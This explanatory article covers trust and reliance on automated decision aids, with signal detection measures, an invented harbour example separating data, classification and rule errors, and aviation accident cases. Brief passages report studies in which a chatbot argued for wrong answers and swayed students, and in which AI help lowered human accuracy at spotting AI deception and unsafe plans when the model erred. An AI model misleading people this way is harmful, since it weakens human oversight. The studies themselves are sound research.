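# How Errors in an Automated Decision Aid Affect Trust and Reliance: Wrong Data, Wrong Classifications and Wrong Rules Compared

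## What are trust in an automated aid and reliance on it, and how are they measured?

An automated decision aid gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. One example is the blind-spot light in a car's wing mirror. A radar measures what is alongside the car, software classifies the echo as "vehicle" or "something else", and a rule turns on the light if a vehicle is close enough to matter. The driver (the operator) checks the light and decides whether to change lanes. A mistake at any of those steps (a dirty sensor, a lorry classified as a crash barrier, a distance threshold that is too short) can leave the light off when it should be on.

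Researchers distinguish trust, which is what people think of an aid, from reliance, which is what people do with its advice. For example, a driver may think well of a blind-spot warning light and still look over one shoulder every time, while another driver who thinks little of it may, when late and tired, pull out because the light is off.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that gives the standard account, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Earlier writers had used the word for a belief, a willingness to rely, or the act of relying. Lee and See put these in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the aid, such as "it has been right all week", shape trust, and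 trust shapes the intention to use the aid. Reliance is the resulting action, if circumstances allow it.

Operators' reliance on an aid often doesn't match their trust in it. An operator who trusts an aid may lack the time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Operators can also rely on an aid they don't trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons for relying that have little to do with trust.

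Lee and See also say that trust rests on an aid's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. A wrong warning is evidence about performance, but an operator who finds out why it was wrong also learns something about process.

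Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. Overtrust exceeds the aid's capability and distrust falls short of it. Matching on average is a fairly weak requirement, and Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. If a driver trusts a light that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time, that trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the aid at the right moment. For example, a driver might trust the light for cars but not for motorcycles, and trust it less in heavy rain.

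Lee and See describe inappropriate reliance with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. For single decisions, the corresponding terms are over-reliance, which means following wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

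An operator can over-rely on an aid in this sense without showing bad judgement. Suppose an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the operator would do worse alone. Unless the operator has some way of telling good advice from bad, the best policy is to follow the aid every time, even though this produces five cases of over-reliance.

### Ratings, agreement and switching

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. Many use the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, on which people rate statements about a system, and a newer version has only three items. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of these questionnaires, reports that scores on both versions change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, and that scores on the short version predict whether people intend to rely on the system. The review also warns that a high or low score cannot by itself establish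 good judgement. High trust is appropriate only if the aid is good, and it is dangerous when the aid is bad.

Self-reported reliance also predicts behaviour only partly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

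Most researchers measure reliance by observing what people do. The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice. But an operator who never looked at the advice would still agree with it whenever both reached the same answer. A better procedure has the operator answer alone, see the advice, and then choose whether to change the answer. This yields the switch fraction, the share of cases in which the operator changes the answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. The procedure may itself affect reliance, because committing to an answer first can make people think harder about the advice.

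When the first answer and the advice already match, the final answer shows nothing about reliance, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. The informative cases are the disagreements. Following a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, they sort these into four outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | What the operator does | Outcome | Label in the scheme |
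|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Rightly keeping | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Wrongly switching | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Rightly switching | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Wrongly keeping | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the operator kept their answer, out of all cases in which they were initially right and the aid was wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share in which the operator switched to the aid's answer, out of all cases in which they were initially wrong and the aid was right. An operator who always made the right choice would score 1 on both.

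In an invented example, two inspectors, Anna and Ben, each disagree with an aid 40 times, and the aid is right in 30 of those cases. Both switch 33 times, so their switch fractions are identical. Anna makes 27 right switches and 6 wrong ones, which gives her 0.9 for relative AI reliance and 0.4 for relative self-reliance. Ben makes 30 right switches and 3 wrong ones, which gives him 1.0 and 0.7. The ratios show that Ben is better at telling good advice from bad, which can't be seen from the switch fraction alone.

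The four outcomes cover every disagreement only if there are two possible answers. With three, as in von Felten and colleagues' own task of telling a cold from influenza or dengue fever, the operator and the aid can disagree and both be wrong. Studies also differ in what they count as over-reliance. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a coarser scheme, which counts it as over-reliance whenever the operator ends with the aid's wrong answer, even if the operator started with that answer. Rates of over-reliance from different experiments may therefore not be comparable.

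### Hits, false alarms and the meaning of silence

An aid that gives warnings can miss an event it should warn about or raise a false alarm when there is no such event. Signal detection theory describes how well the aid avoids both errors. In this theory, the event to be detected is a signal and everything else is noise. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, apply the theory to both the aid and the operator, since both are detectors with imperfect evidence. Each observes some quantity that tends to be higher for signals than for noise. Because the values for signals and noise overlap, each needs a threshold above which it answers "signal".

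The hit rate H is the share of signals that get a warning, and the false alarm rate F is the share of noise cases that get one. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If signals and noise both follow normal distributions of equal spread, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

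Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the detector distinguishes signals from noise, and a d′ of 0 means it cannot distinguish them at all. The criterion (c) is the detector's threshold for warning. A c of 0 is neutral, a negative c means the detector is biased towards warning, and a positive c means it is biased against warning.

Douer and Meyer built two aids for a simulated factory inspection, in which a red light marked an item as defective and a green light marked it as sound. The weaker aid had H = 0.69 and F = 0.31. The z values are about 0.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 1.0 and c is 0. The better aid had H = 0.87 and F = 0.13, so d′ is about 2.3 and c is again 0. Lowering the weaker aid's threshold until H = 0.84 and F = 0.50 would make it catch more defects but also flag half of the sound items. Its d′ would still be 1.0, but c would fall to −0.5.

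The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how common signals are. In the factory task, 40% of items were defective, and a red light from the weaker aid was right 60% of the time. Von Felten and colleagues give a textbook example from breast cancer screening, where signals are rarer. If 1% of the women have cancer, and a test catches 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women, only about 7% of positive results are correct. That test's d′ is about 2.1, not far below the better factory aid's.

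Compliance means acting on an alarm. Meyer, who introduced the distinction in 2001, used "reliance" only for the response to silence, when the operator assumes that all is well and attends to something else. Lee and See use "reliance" to cover both responses, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's sense. Douer and Meyer describe compliance and reliance on silence as somewhat independent and affected by different things, which is one reason to expect misses and false alarms to have different effects.

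An operator who trusts a silent aid too much may overlook a real problem, which is an error of omission. An operator who acts on a wrong warning or recommendation makes an error of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found both errors among novices and experts, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent these errors.

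Signal detection also gives a way to measure how much weight an operator puts on an aid without asking for a first answer. The best policy is to answer "signal" when the evidence favours a signal by more than this ratio:

β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [gain from being right about noise / gain from being right about a signal]

Here p is the probability of a signal, and each gain is the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong answer. In the factory task the gains were 2 points for sound items and 3 for defective ones, so with p = 0.4 the ratio is 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. A red light from the weaker aid raises p to 0.60 and lowers the ratio to about 0.45, while a green light lowers p to 0.23 and raises the ratio to about 2.2. A sensible inspector therefore needs less evidence to call an item defective after a red light and more after a green one. The distance between the inspector's thresholds after red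 and after green measures the weight given to the aid, and it is zero if the inspector ignores the lights.

Sixty students judged each item by the length of a rectangle on a screen. For half of them, Douer and Meyer made the rectangles hard to tell apart, so that the students' own d′ was about 1. With the better aid, these students should have kept their thresholds 3.9 standard deviations apart, but they kept them 2.0 apart. Their d′ with the aid was 2.0, lower than the 2.3 of the aid alone. This is a clear case of under-reliance, because they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

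### Low trust, high reliance

Another experiment produced the opposite combination. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against whichever answer the student had first given.

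The students noticed the errors but still adopted the consistently wrong chatbot's answer 61% of the time in the fifth conversation. When asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow the chatbot in a real situation, they rated it 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for one that had been right every time.

Some of that gap comes from the design. The fifth question was one the student had been least confident about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The chatbot was also right in half of the fifth conversations, so much of the switching did no harm. Still, 61% is well above 40%, and the students could not have known that the chatbot's accuracy was about to improve. It had been wrong every time until then, so on a two-choice question its disagreement was a reason for them to keep their own answers.

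Self-confidence, which Lee and See had named as a separate influence on reliance, explains much of the rest. During the opening conversations, the wrong chatbot's success in changing students' minds fell from 56% to 35% on questions where they felt sure, and rose again when they were close to guessing. In a later experiment, the final question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and a consistently wrong chatbot persuaded only 21% of those who had received feedback. The final questions differed between the experiments, so 61% and 21% are not directly comparable, but in every experiment the less confident people were easier to persuade.

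Feedback mattered at least as much. When a second group of students went through the original procedure without being told the correct answers, they followed the consistently wrong chatbot 89% of the time and the consistently right one 90% of the time. They rated the wrong chatbot 3.9 and the right one 4.5, but the difference was not significant.

### Why accuracy has to be split

The accuracy of the final decisions matters more in practice than trust or reliance, and Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 studies measured it. A single overall accuracy figure can hide a large change. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Sampura Research, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by an AI model and judging whether a planned action was unsafe. Some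 people worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from the AI model Claude Sonnet, in random order and each with a short rationale.

Shi and colleagues scored the most common answer of three people on each question. Overall accuracy was similar without the model's help (62.5%) and with it (61.7%), but the difference depended on whether the model had been right when answering on its own. Accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help on questions the model had answered correctly, but only 20.6% with help, compared with 36.7% without it, on questions the model had answered incorrectly.

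The figures fit together once each change is weighted by its share of the questions. The model was right on 65.3% of them and wrong on 34.7%:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

The same pattern appeared with a second model, Google's Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. With its help, accuracy rose slightly overall, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong.

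These comparisons do not establish that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment. They also scored the model on answers it gave by itself, which were not always the ones people saw. One result does suggest that the advice influenced people's choices. In a set of questions about deception, the model's top candidate was sometimes wrong when another on the list was right. In those cases, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time, even though the screen did not show which candidate the model ranked highest.

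The same split applies to warnings. On detailed plans that were unsafe, people working alone gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people shown candidate answers. Accuracy on safe plans was higher with candidate answers. The unassisted group for that task had only eleven people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In signal detection terms, the hit rate and the false alarm rate both fell, as they do when people use a stricter criterion for calling a plan unsafe. An overall accuracy score would count a missed danger and a needless alarm as the same mistake.

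## How do wrong data, a wrong classification and a wrong rule each produce wrong advice?

Two aids can miss the same number of dangers for quite different reasons. One may have measured something wrongly, while the other measured everything correctly and then followed a bad rule. To keep such cases apart, it helps to write an aid as a chain:

data x → category k = g(x) → advice a = f(k, x)

The data x are everything the aid has recorded about a case, such as a speed reading and a camera image. The function g sorts the case into a category k, and the rule f turns the category and the data into advice. The rule usually needs both. For example, a blind-spot light that responded to the category "vehicle" regardless of distance would stay on for most of a drive through town.

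Let x*, k* and a* stand for the data, category and advice that would have been right. Wrong advice (a ≠ a*) can then arise in three ways:

- Data error: x ≠ x*, and the difference matters.
- Classification error: x = x*, but g(x) ≠ k*.
- Rule error: x = x* and k = k*, but f(k, x) ≠ a*.

Each definition assumes that the earlier links are sound, so a case with several faults counts under the earliest one. "Data" means the input for the case at hand. If an image classifier trained on mislabelled photographs labels a clear picture of a tanker as a cargo ship, that is a classification error, even though bad training data caused it.

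A fault produces wrong advice only if it changes the advice, and many faults do not. If a sensor reads 16 knots for a ship travelling at 18, and the limit is 12, the advice is the same as it would be with the correct speed. Reliability, measured as the share of correct outputs, is not lowered by such faults.

### Three faulty aids in one harbour

Take an invented harbour where tankers may not exceed 12 knots. An aid measures the speed of each ship, uses a camera image to classify it as a tanker or a cargo ship, and warns the operator about any tanker above the limit. One day's traffic is 100 ships:

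| | Above 12 knots | Below 12 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Tankers | 30 | 20 |
| Cargo ships | 10 | 40 |

A sound aid would give 30 warnings. Three other versions each have one fault. In version (a), the speed sensor reads 10 of the fast tankers as slow. In version (b), the classifier labels 10 of the fast tankers as cargo ships. In version (c), someone has set the limit at 15 knots, and 10 tankers travel between 12 and 15 knots.

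All three versions correctly warn about 20 ships and give no warning about the other 80, 10 of which are speeding tankers. Each has a hit rate of 20/30, a false alarm rate of 0/70 and an accuracy of 90%. Signal detection theory can't distinguish the three versions either, because it uses the same hit and false alarm rates.

The work of finding the misses is very different, though. An operator who sees only the aid's silence, and doesn't know which step is faulty, has to check all 80 silent cases. One check in eight will turn up a speeding tanker. An operator who knows the faulty step, and can see the speed and type that the aid recorded for each ship, has much less to do:

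- In (a), only the apparently slow tankers need checking. There are 30 of them, 20 that really are slow and 10 that are not. Cargo ships drop out, because the aid has their type right and they need no warning at any speed.
- In (b), the operator needs to check the 20 apparently fast cargo ships, half of which are tankers. The apparently slow cargo ships can be left alone, since even a tanker among them would be within the limit.
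- In (c), the misses are the 10 tankers with recorded speeds between 12 and 15 knots, and there is nothing else to sift through.

Part of this saving comes from seeing the records and part from knowing which step is faulty. Suppose the operator can see the records but does not know which step is faulty. If no ship has two faults at once, the operator can safely skip the 40 ships that appear to be slow cargo ships, because one of them could be a speeding tanker only if the aid had both its speed and its type wrong. That leaves 40 ships to check in every version. Knowing the faulty step then reduces the 40 to 30, 20 or 10, depending on the version.

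Each version also needs a different kind of check. The next table shows how many of the 10 misses an operator would find by making one kind of check on all 80 silent cases and relying on the aid for everything else.

| Check | (a) Wrong speed | (b) Wrong type | (c) Wrong limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a second speed reading | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Look at the ship | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Compare the aid's limit with the harbour's | 0 | 0 | 10 |

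A check that finds no errors can mislead the operator as well as waste effort. An operator who suspects the sensor in version (b) could take 80 new speed readings, find that they all agree with the aid, and reasonably conclude that the aid is working. In version (c), looking at the ships would not help, because everything on the screen is true, so the operator has to know the right limit from another source.

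The misses also differ in severity. Version (c) misses only tankers going 15 knots or slower, while (a) and (b) could each miss one going 20 knots. But (c) will miss every tanker in the band, every day, until someone changes the number.

### How the chain relates to the stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide what a machine does for a person into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and the model is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. The first three roughly match the chain, with data errors arising in acquisition, classification errors in analysis and rule errors in decision selection. Action implementation has no counterpart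 in the chain because an aid leaves the decision to the operator.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for supervising a space capsule's simulated life-support system, in which nine malfunctions could occur. One aid only diagnosed the malfunction. Another added a list of actions to take, and a third also carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed the plan. All three could make a classification error by giving the wrong diagnosis. But the diagnosis-only aid could not recommend the wrong remedy, because operators using it had to apply the rule for choosing a remedy themselves.

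Operators could verify most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. For the most complex malfunctions, they also had to intervene in the system to be sure.

The stages correspond only loosely to the links in several places. The stages describe which functions a machine performs, but the link that fails may lie outside those functions. For example, a machine that performs only analysis can still give a wrong result because somebody entered a wrong number.

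Warning thresholds are harder to classify. In the chain, the threshold belongs to the rule f, so the 15-knot limit is a rule error. By the stages, it would be an analysis error. Manzey and colleagues class an alarm that identifies a critical situation as support for information analysis, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), which models automation on Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge, puts alarm thresholds earlier still, in the same box as the sensors. The threshold is the same number in all three schemes, so anyone comparing studies has to look at what the experimenters changed, not what they called it.

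The type of error also depends on which system one is describing. A defective sensor, one of the nine malfunctions in the space capsule, is a data fault for the life-support system. For the diagnostic aid that monitors that system, "defective sensor" is a category, and an aid that reports a blocked valve instead has made a classification error.

### Where the links are hard to separate

An error in the data can cause an error in classification. Suppose the harbour's classifier uses speed as a clue to a ship's type, and the sensor reads a tanker at 13 knots as doing 19. The classifier labels the tanker a cargo ship because of its apparent speed, and the aid gives no alert. On the screen this looks the same as version (b). Looking at the ship will reveal the miss, but not the sensor error behind it. By the definitions above, this is a data error, since the classification would have been right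 if the speed had been.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, are a real case of the same kind. They involved MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. MCAS acted on its own instead of advising the pilots, but its steps can be separated in the same way. According to van Paassen and colleagues, it required three conditions: a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. A faulty sensor reported a high angle from the start of the flight. Once the other two conditions held, the software treated an ordinary climb as a stall and pushed the nose down, as its rule required.

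None of this would have happened with a correct reading, so the case counts as a data error. But Boeing's later fix also changed the rule. The updated software requires the two angle sensors to agree within 5.5 degrees, and it won't activate again during the same high-angle event. Van Paassen and colleagues add that a person watching the signal would have blamed the sensor, because an aircraft that is accelerating and climbing normally can't have been stalling the whole time.

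The original rule was correct if a rule only has to give the right output for correct data. If it also has to cope with the readings a broken sensor can produce, it was defective, and the accidents involved both wrong data and a wrong rule. The narrower standard is more useful for an operator, who needs to know what to check, but a designer should probably use the stricter one.

Mislabelling can be a data error rather than a classification error, as it was on Qantas flight 72 in 2008. The aircraft's electronics sent some values under the wrong data label, and the resulting errors in the angle-of-attack data were brief enough to pass the validation checks. The electronics had mislabelled a number on its way to the software, not the situation that the software was judging. Van Paassen and colleagues regard the case as a combination of a basic fault and a flaw in the design of the algorithm.

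Two faults can also cancel each other out. If the harbour's sensor reads 3 knots too high and the limit is set at 15, a tanker doing 13 knots reads as 16 and triggers a warning, while one doing 11 reads as 14 and does not. All 100 ships get the right advice. If a technician then repairs the sensor, the aid becomes version (c) and its accuracy drops from 100% to 90%. A clean track record is therefore good evidence that the advice is right, but weaker evidence that each step works.

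A wrong classification is harder to tell from a wrong rule in many learned models, because they have no separate steps. A neural network might take in the camera image and the speed and output "warn" or "stay silent" directly, so that a = h(x). One can always rewrite h as a classification followed by a rule, but in more than one way. If the network stays silent about tankers at 13 knots, an engineer could say that it recognises tankers but uses too high a speed limit, or that it only recognises a tanker when the ship is doing more than 15 knots, and both explanations would fit the outputs equally well.

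Experiments on the network can narrow this down a little. If the engineer feeds in the same images with different speeds and the warnings always begin at 15 knots, "wrong limit" is the convenient description. It predicts what the network will do, but it doesn't show that anything inside the network corresponds to "tanker". Concept bottleneck models avoid this difficulty by design, because they first predict named concepts and then calculate the output from those alone.

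Having a separate classifier doesn't always make it clear whether the classification or the rule is wrong. Many classifiers output a probability, and someone has to choose a cut-off. If the software gives a tanker a 60% chance of being a tanker, and the aid warns only above 80%, the missing warning could be blamed on the classifier or on the cut-off. If the classifier gives tankers and cargo ships much the same scores, its sensitivity is poor and g is at fault. If the scores separate them well but the cut-off, or criterion, is in the wrong place, it makes more sense to call this a rule error, because the right cut-off depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

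Operators may not be able to tell these kinds of error apart. Cars with driver assistance sometimes brake for no apparent reason, which is known as phantom braking. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the failure is often in the sensors or in the learned software that interprets the camera images. The driver feels the same jolt in both cases and has no quick way to override the braking.

### The dispute over classifying failures

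Researchers have not agreed on how to classify automation failures, or on whether to classify them at all. The recent argument began with Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*. They complained that the field relied on the idea of automation failure without explaining it, and that this had caused confusion about which failures can properly test predictions of human performance. They argued that defining automation failure too narrowly or too broadly limits what models of human performance can explain, and they reviewed three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow view.

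Their taxonomy has three main categories: elementary failures, which are isolated failures of components; systemic failures, which come from how equipment, logic and functions interact; and breakdowns in human-automation interaction. A separate group covers slips and misconceptions by people and organisations.

The article drew fifteen commentaries. Van Paassen and colleagues thought that its categories described the visible symptoms of design problems, and they proposed a complementary set based on how people and automation interact. Only part of their scheme lines up with the chain:

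| Class | What goes wrong | Nearest link |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, data connection, power supply or actuator fails | Data |
| Design-induced | The automation works as programmed, but the designers had a different goal or did not foresee the situation | Rule |
| Coordination | The operator cannot see, understand or control what the automation is doing | None |
| Systemic | Several functions, or several users of the same input, interfere with each other | Any or several |

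Their example of a design-induced failure is a device that opened a 737 MAX's flight deck door when the cabin lost pressure. The device worked as designed, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it. For systemic failure, they cite the 2009 Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam. The automatic throttle wrongly entered the mode for the last moments of a landing and cut the power, while the autopilot kept holding the aircraft to its vertical path. The aircraft then stalled.

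This scheme has no separate category for classification errors. Van Paassen and colleagues treat the interpretation of images as part of sensing, and they discuss phantom braking under coordination because the driver can't react in time. That may suit aircraft, where most inputs are measurements of pressure, angle or speed. It suits an aid that sorts ships, tumours or e-mails less well, because such an aid can misclassify an item even when its sensors work perfectly.

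They point out that an engineer may not consider a sensor part of the automation, and so may say the automation hasn't failed when the sensor does. Operators care about whether the function works, so they see a broken sensor as a failure of the automation. Data errors therefore belong in the comparison.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that the field needs a classification to make progress. One of her objections is that the labels influence where blame falls after an accident. The term "automation failure" leads investigators to the technology, while "human performance challenges" leads them to the operator's training or responsibility. Neither term helps much in holding an organisation or a regulator to account. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Skraaning and Jamieson count operators who don't know the automation because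 they lack training among the human and organisational slips, but the cause may be an interface that is hard to learn from. Deciding when a system counts as "overly complex" also takes judgement.

Chiou still thought an imperfect taxonomy could help in testing systems before and during their use. She suggested replacing columns, which imply exclusive categories, with labels that can overlap, so that the people responsible for different parts of a system would have to work on the same problem together. This suits the chain well, because the 737 MAX case could be labelled both "data" and "rule" without anyone having to decide which was the true cause.

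She also mentions a kind of failure that does not fit in the chain. Hospitals combine monitoring devices from different sources, and together the devices can produce so many alarms that staff stop responding, though each device may be working to its specification. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, similarly widens the subject to systems made up of several people and several machines.

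Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, sees some value in thinking about the form of failure, but objects that human factors specialists should mainly specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and the result is still unsafe. The harbour example partly supports him, because the operator can't narrow the search without seeing the recorded speeds and types. It also suggests that the form of failure matters, because a screen that showed only the recorded speed would help with a wrong limit if the operator knew the right one, but wouldn't expose a wrong label.

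Neither taxonomy came with evidence that operators respond differently to its different classes. Whether they do has to be tested empirically.

### From a fault to its correction

McBride, Rogers and Fisk divide error management into detecting, understanding and correcting an error. They reviewed research on automation and on human error, and sorted the influences on this process into automation, person, task and emergent variables. In the harbour, the faulty link would be an automation variable, the operator's knowledge of the local speed limit would be a person variable, and the time it takes to get a second speed reading would be a task variable. Trust is an emergent variable because it develops as the operator works with the aid.

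An operator can sometimes correct an error without fully understanding it. Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to handle a failure of MCAS with the existing procedure for runaway trim, in which the system that adjusts the aircraft's pitch moves when it shouldn't. Crews can follow that procedure without knowing that a sensor is at fault. But van Paassen and colleagues explain that the same sensor also fed other functions. The captain's instruments showed an altitude more than 200 feet too low and a speed 13 knots too low. A low-airspeed warning came on, the captain's control column shook to signal a stall, and another message reported a mismatch in the system that sets how stiff the controls feel. The pilots were already trying to diagnose several apparent problems when MCAS began to push the nose down. Van Paassen and colleagues compare decoding such indications to debugging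 software.

A single data error can therefore produce several symptoms at once, because many functions share the same input. A wrong limit in one rule is likely to produce only one symptom, which may go unnoticed. In the harbour, the operator might detect version (a) when two speed readings disagree, or version (b) when a ship labelled "cargo ship" on the screen is visibly a tanker through the window. In version (c), there is no such mismatch for the operator to notice.

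Once the operator understands version (c), however, it is the easiest to correct. They can watch for tankers between 12 and 15 knots and catch every miss without leaving the desk, even if nobody fixes the aid. In version (a), an operator who understands the error still has to take a second speed reading for each of the 30 apparently slow tankers until someone repairs the sensor, and 20 of those readings will show that the aid was right.

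## What do people do when the data behind the advice are wrong?

In version (a) of the harbour aid, the speed sensor read ten fast tankers as slow. Bad data can also come from other sources, and an operator's chance of noticing the error depends a good deal on how the data went wrong.

### Which data errors can an operator see?

A sensor can fail outright or develop a bias. Outright failure is often easy to spot, since a speed of −40 knots is impossible and a reading that stays at exactly 9.0 all afternoon is suspicious. A bias is harder to spot because the readings can still look plausible. If the harbour's sensor reads 3 knots low, a tanker doing 14 knots appears to be doing 11, which is an ordinary speed for a tanker. Watching the display for longer won't help, because every reading is low by the same amount.

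Random noise, unlike bias, averages out. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 knots, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of 2/√n knots, or half a knot for 16 readings. The operator can also recognize noise from jumps between readings, because a loaded tanker can't go from 9 knots to 14 and back in ten seconds. The operator can't see these jumps if the aid shows only its advice or only the latest reading.

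Records can be missing or out of date. An empty field or an old date is obvious if it appears on the screen, but some software fills gaps with a default value or calculates without the missing item, and the advice then looks the same as any other. People also enter wrong values. An age of 430 is obviously wrong, but users can spot 34 entered in place of 43 only if something else in the record contradicts it.

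An operator with only one data source can therefore catch values that are impossible, unsteady or visibly missing. To catch a wrong value that is steady and believable, the operator needs a measurement from another source.

### Noisy reports and a misleading label

In 2016 a team led from the US Army Research Laboratory published two experiments on unreliable information in a simulated command task. Players read text reports giving the locations of targets on a grid and sent units to capture them, without help from an automated aid. The results therefore apply to aids only by analogy, with each report treated as an input that may be wrong.

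In the first experiment, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory received one, five or nine reports about each target. Each report had a 50% chance of being right and was otherwise off by one square. Several reports together could reveal the target's exact position. For example, if one report put the target at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8. A computer program that perfectly combined the reports captured targets much faster when it had more of them, but the people did not. They took an average of 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Extra reports help only if players combine them, and these players had a new target every 15 seconds.

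The second experiment used 28 pairs of students, one handling the reports and the other the units. Reports now came from two sources, one 90% accurate and the other 10%. In one round the screen labelled the sources correctly, in another it gave no labels, and in a third it swapped the labels, so the good source appeared as "10% accurate". The mix of good and bad reports was the same throughout. Average capture times were 11.2 seconds with correct labels, 13.2 with none and 17.0 with swapped ones. Times were significantly longer with swapped labels than with correct labels or none, but they were not significantly shorter with correct labels than with none.

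The players could have detected the swap because each source reported twice on every target. If a source's errors were independent and equally likely in all four directions, the good source's two reports would have matched about 81% of the time and the bad one's about 21%. Noticing this takes some attention, though, and the label was already on the screen. A unit needed three seconds to cross a square, so the time lost per target with the swapped label, compared with the correct one, was equivalent to about two squares of travel.

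The evidence that swapped labels affected trust is weaker. Players rated their trust in their partner lowest when the labels were swapped, but the difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, some players blamed their partner for a fault in the display. Trust in the partner fell more clearly, from 3.76 to 3.42 on a four-point scale, when both players could see all the information instead of only what their role required. The researchers suggest that people who can see their partner's data start to second-guess their partner's decisions. Capture times did not get significantly worse.

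### When the aid lacks part of the picture

An aid's data can be accurate and still be wrong for the case because something important is missing. In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) had 17 people re-plan the routes of surveillance assets at short notice. They worked by hand, with an aid that recommended a plan, or with a version that also displayed the factors affecting how reliable the recommendation was. This display was meant to let people judge whether the data behind the aid's algorithm suited the mission. The aid was right in 80% of cases.

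People covered more of what they were supposed to watch with a correct aid than they did by hand. Their performance suffered when the aid was wrong, but less so with the contextual display. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, at 17 people, and the reported benefit was in performance, which doesn't establish that trust became better calibrated.

*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports a less hopeful result from an experiment in which radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. The experiment measured how closely their judgements agreed with a fully informed benchmark. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it could add the most. When the radiologists also saw the AI's prediction, this pattern reversed, and they got less out of the history even though it contained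 information the AI lacked.

People who deploy an aid with known gaps usually count on the operator to fill them, but here the advice interfered with that. One possible reason for the contrast with Rovira and colleagues is that their display tied the extra information to the reliability of the recommendation, while a radiologist can't tell from a clinical history when to doubt the AI. This is only a guess, because the tasks differ so much.

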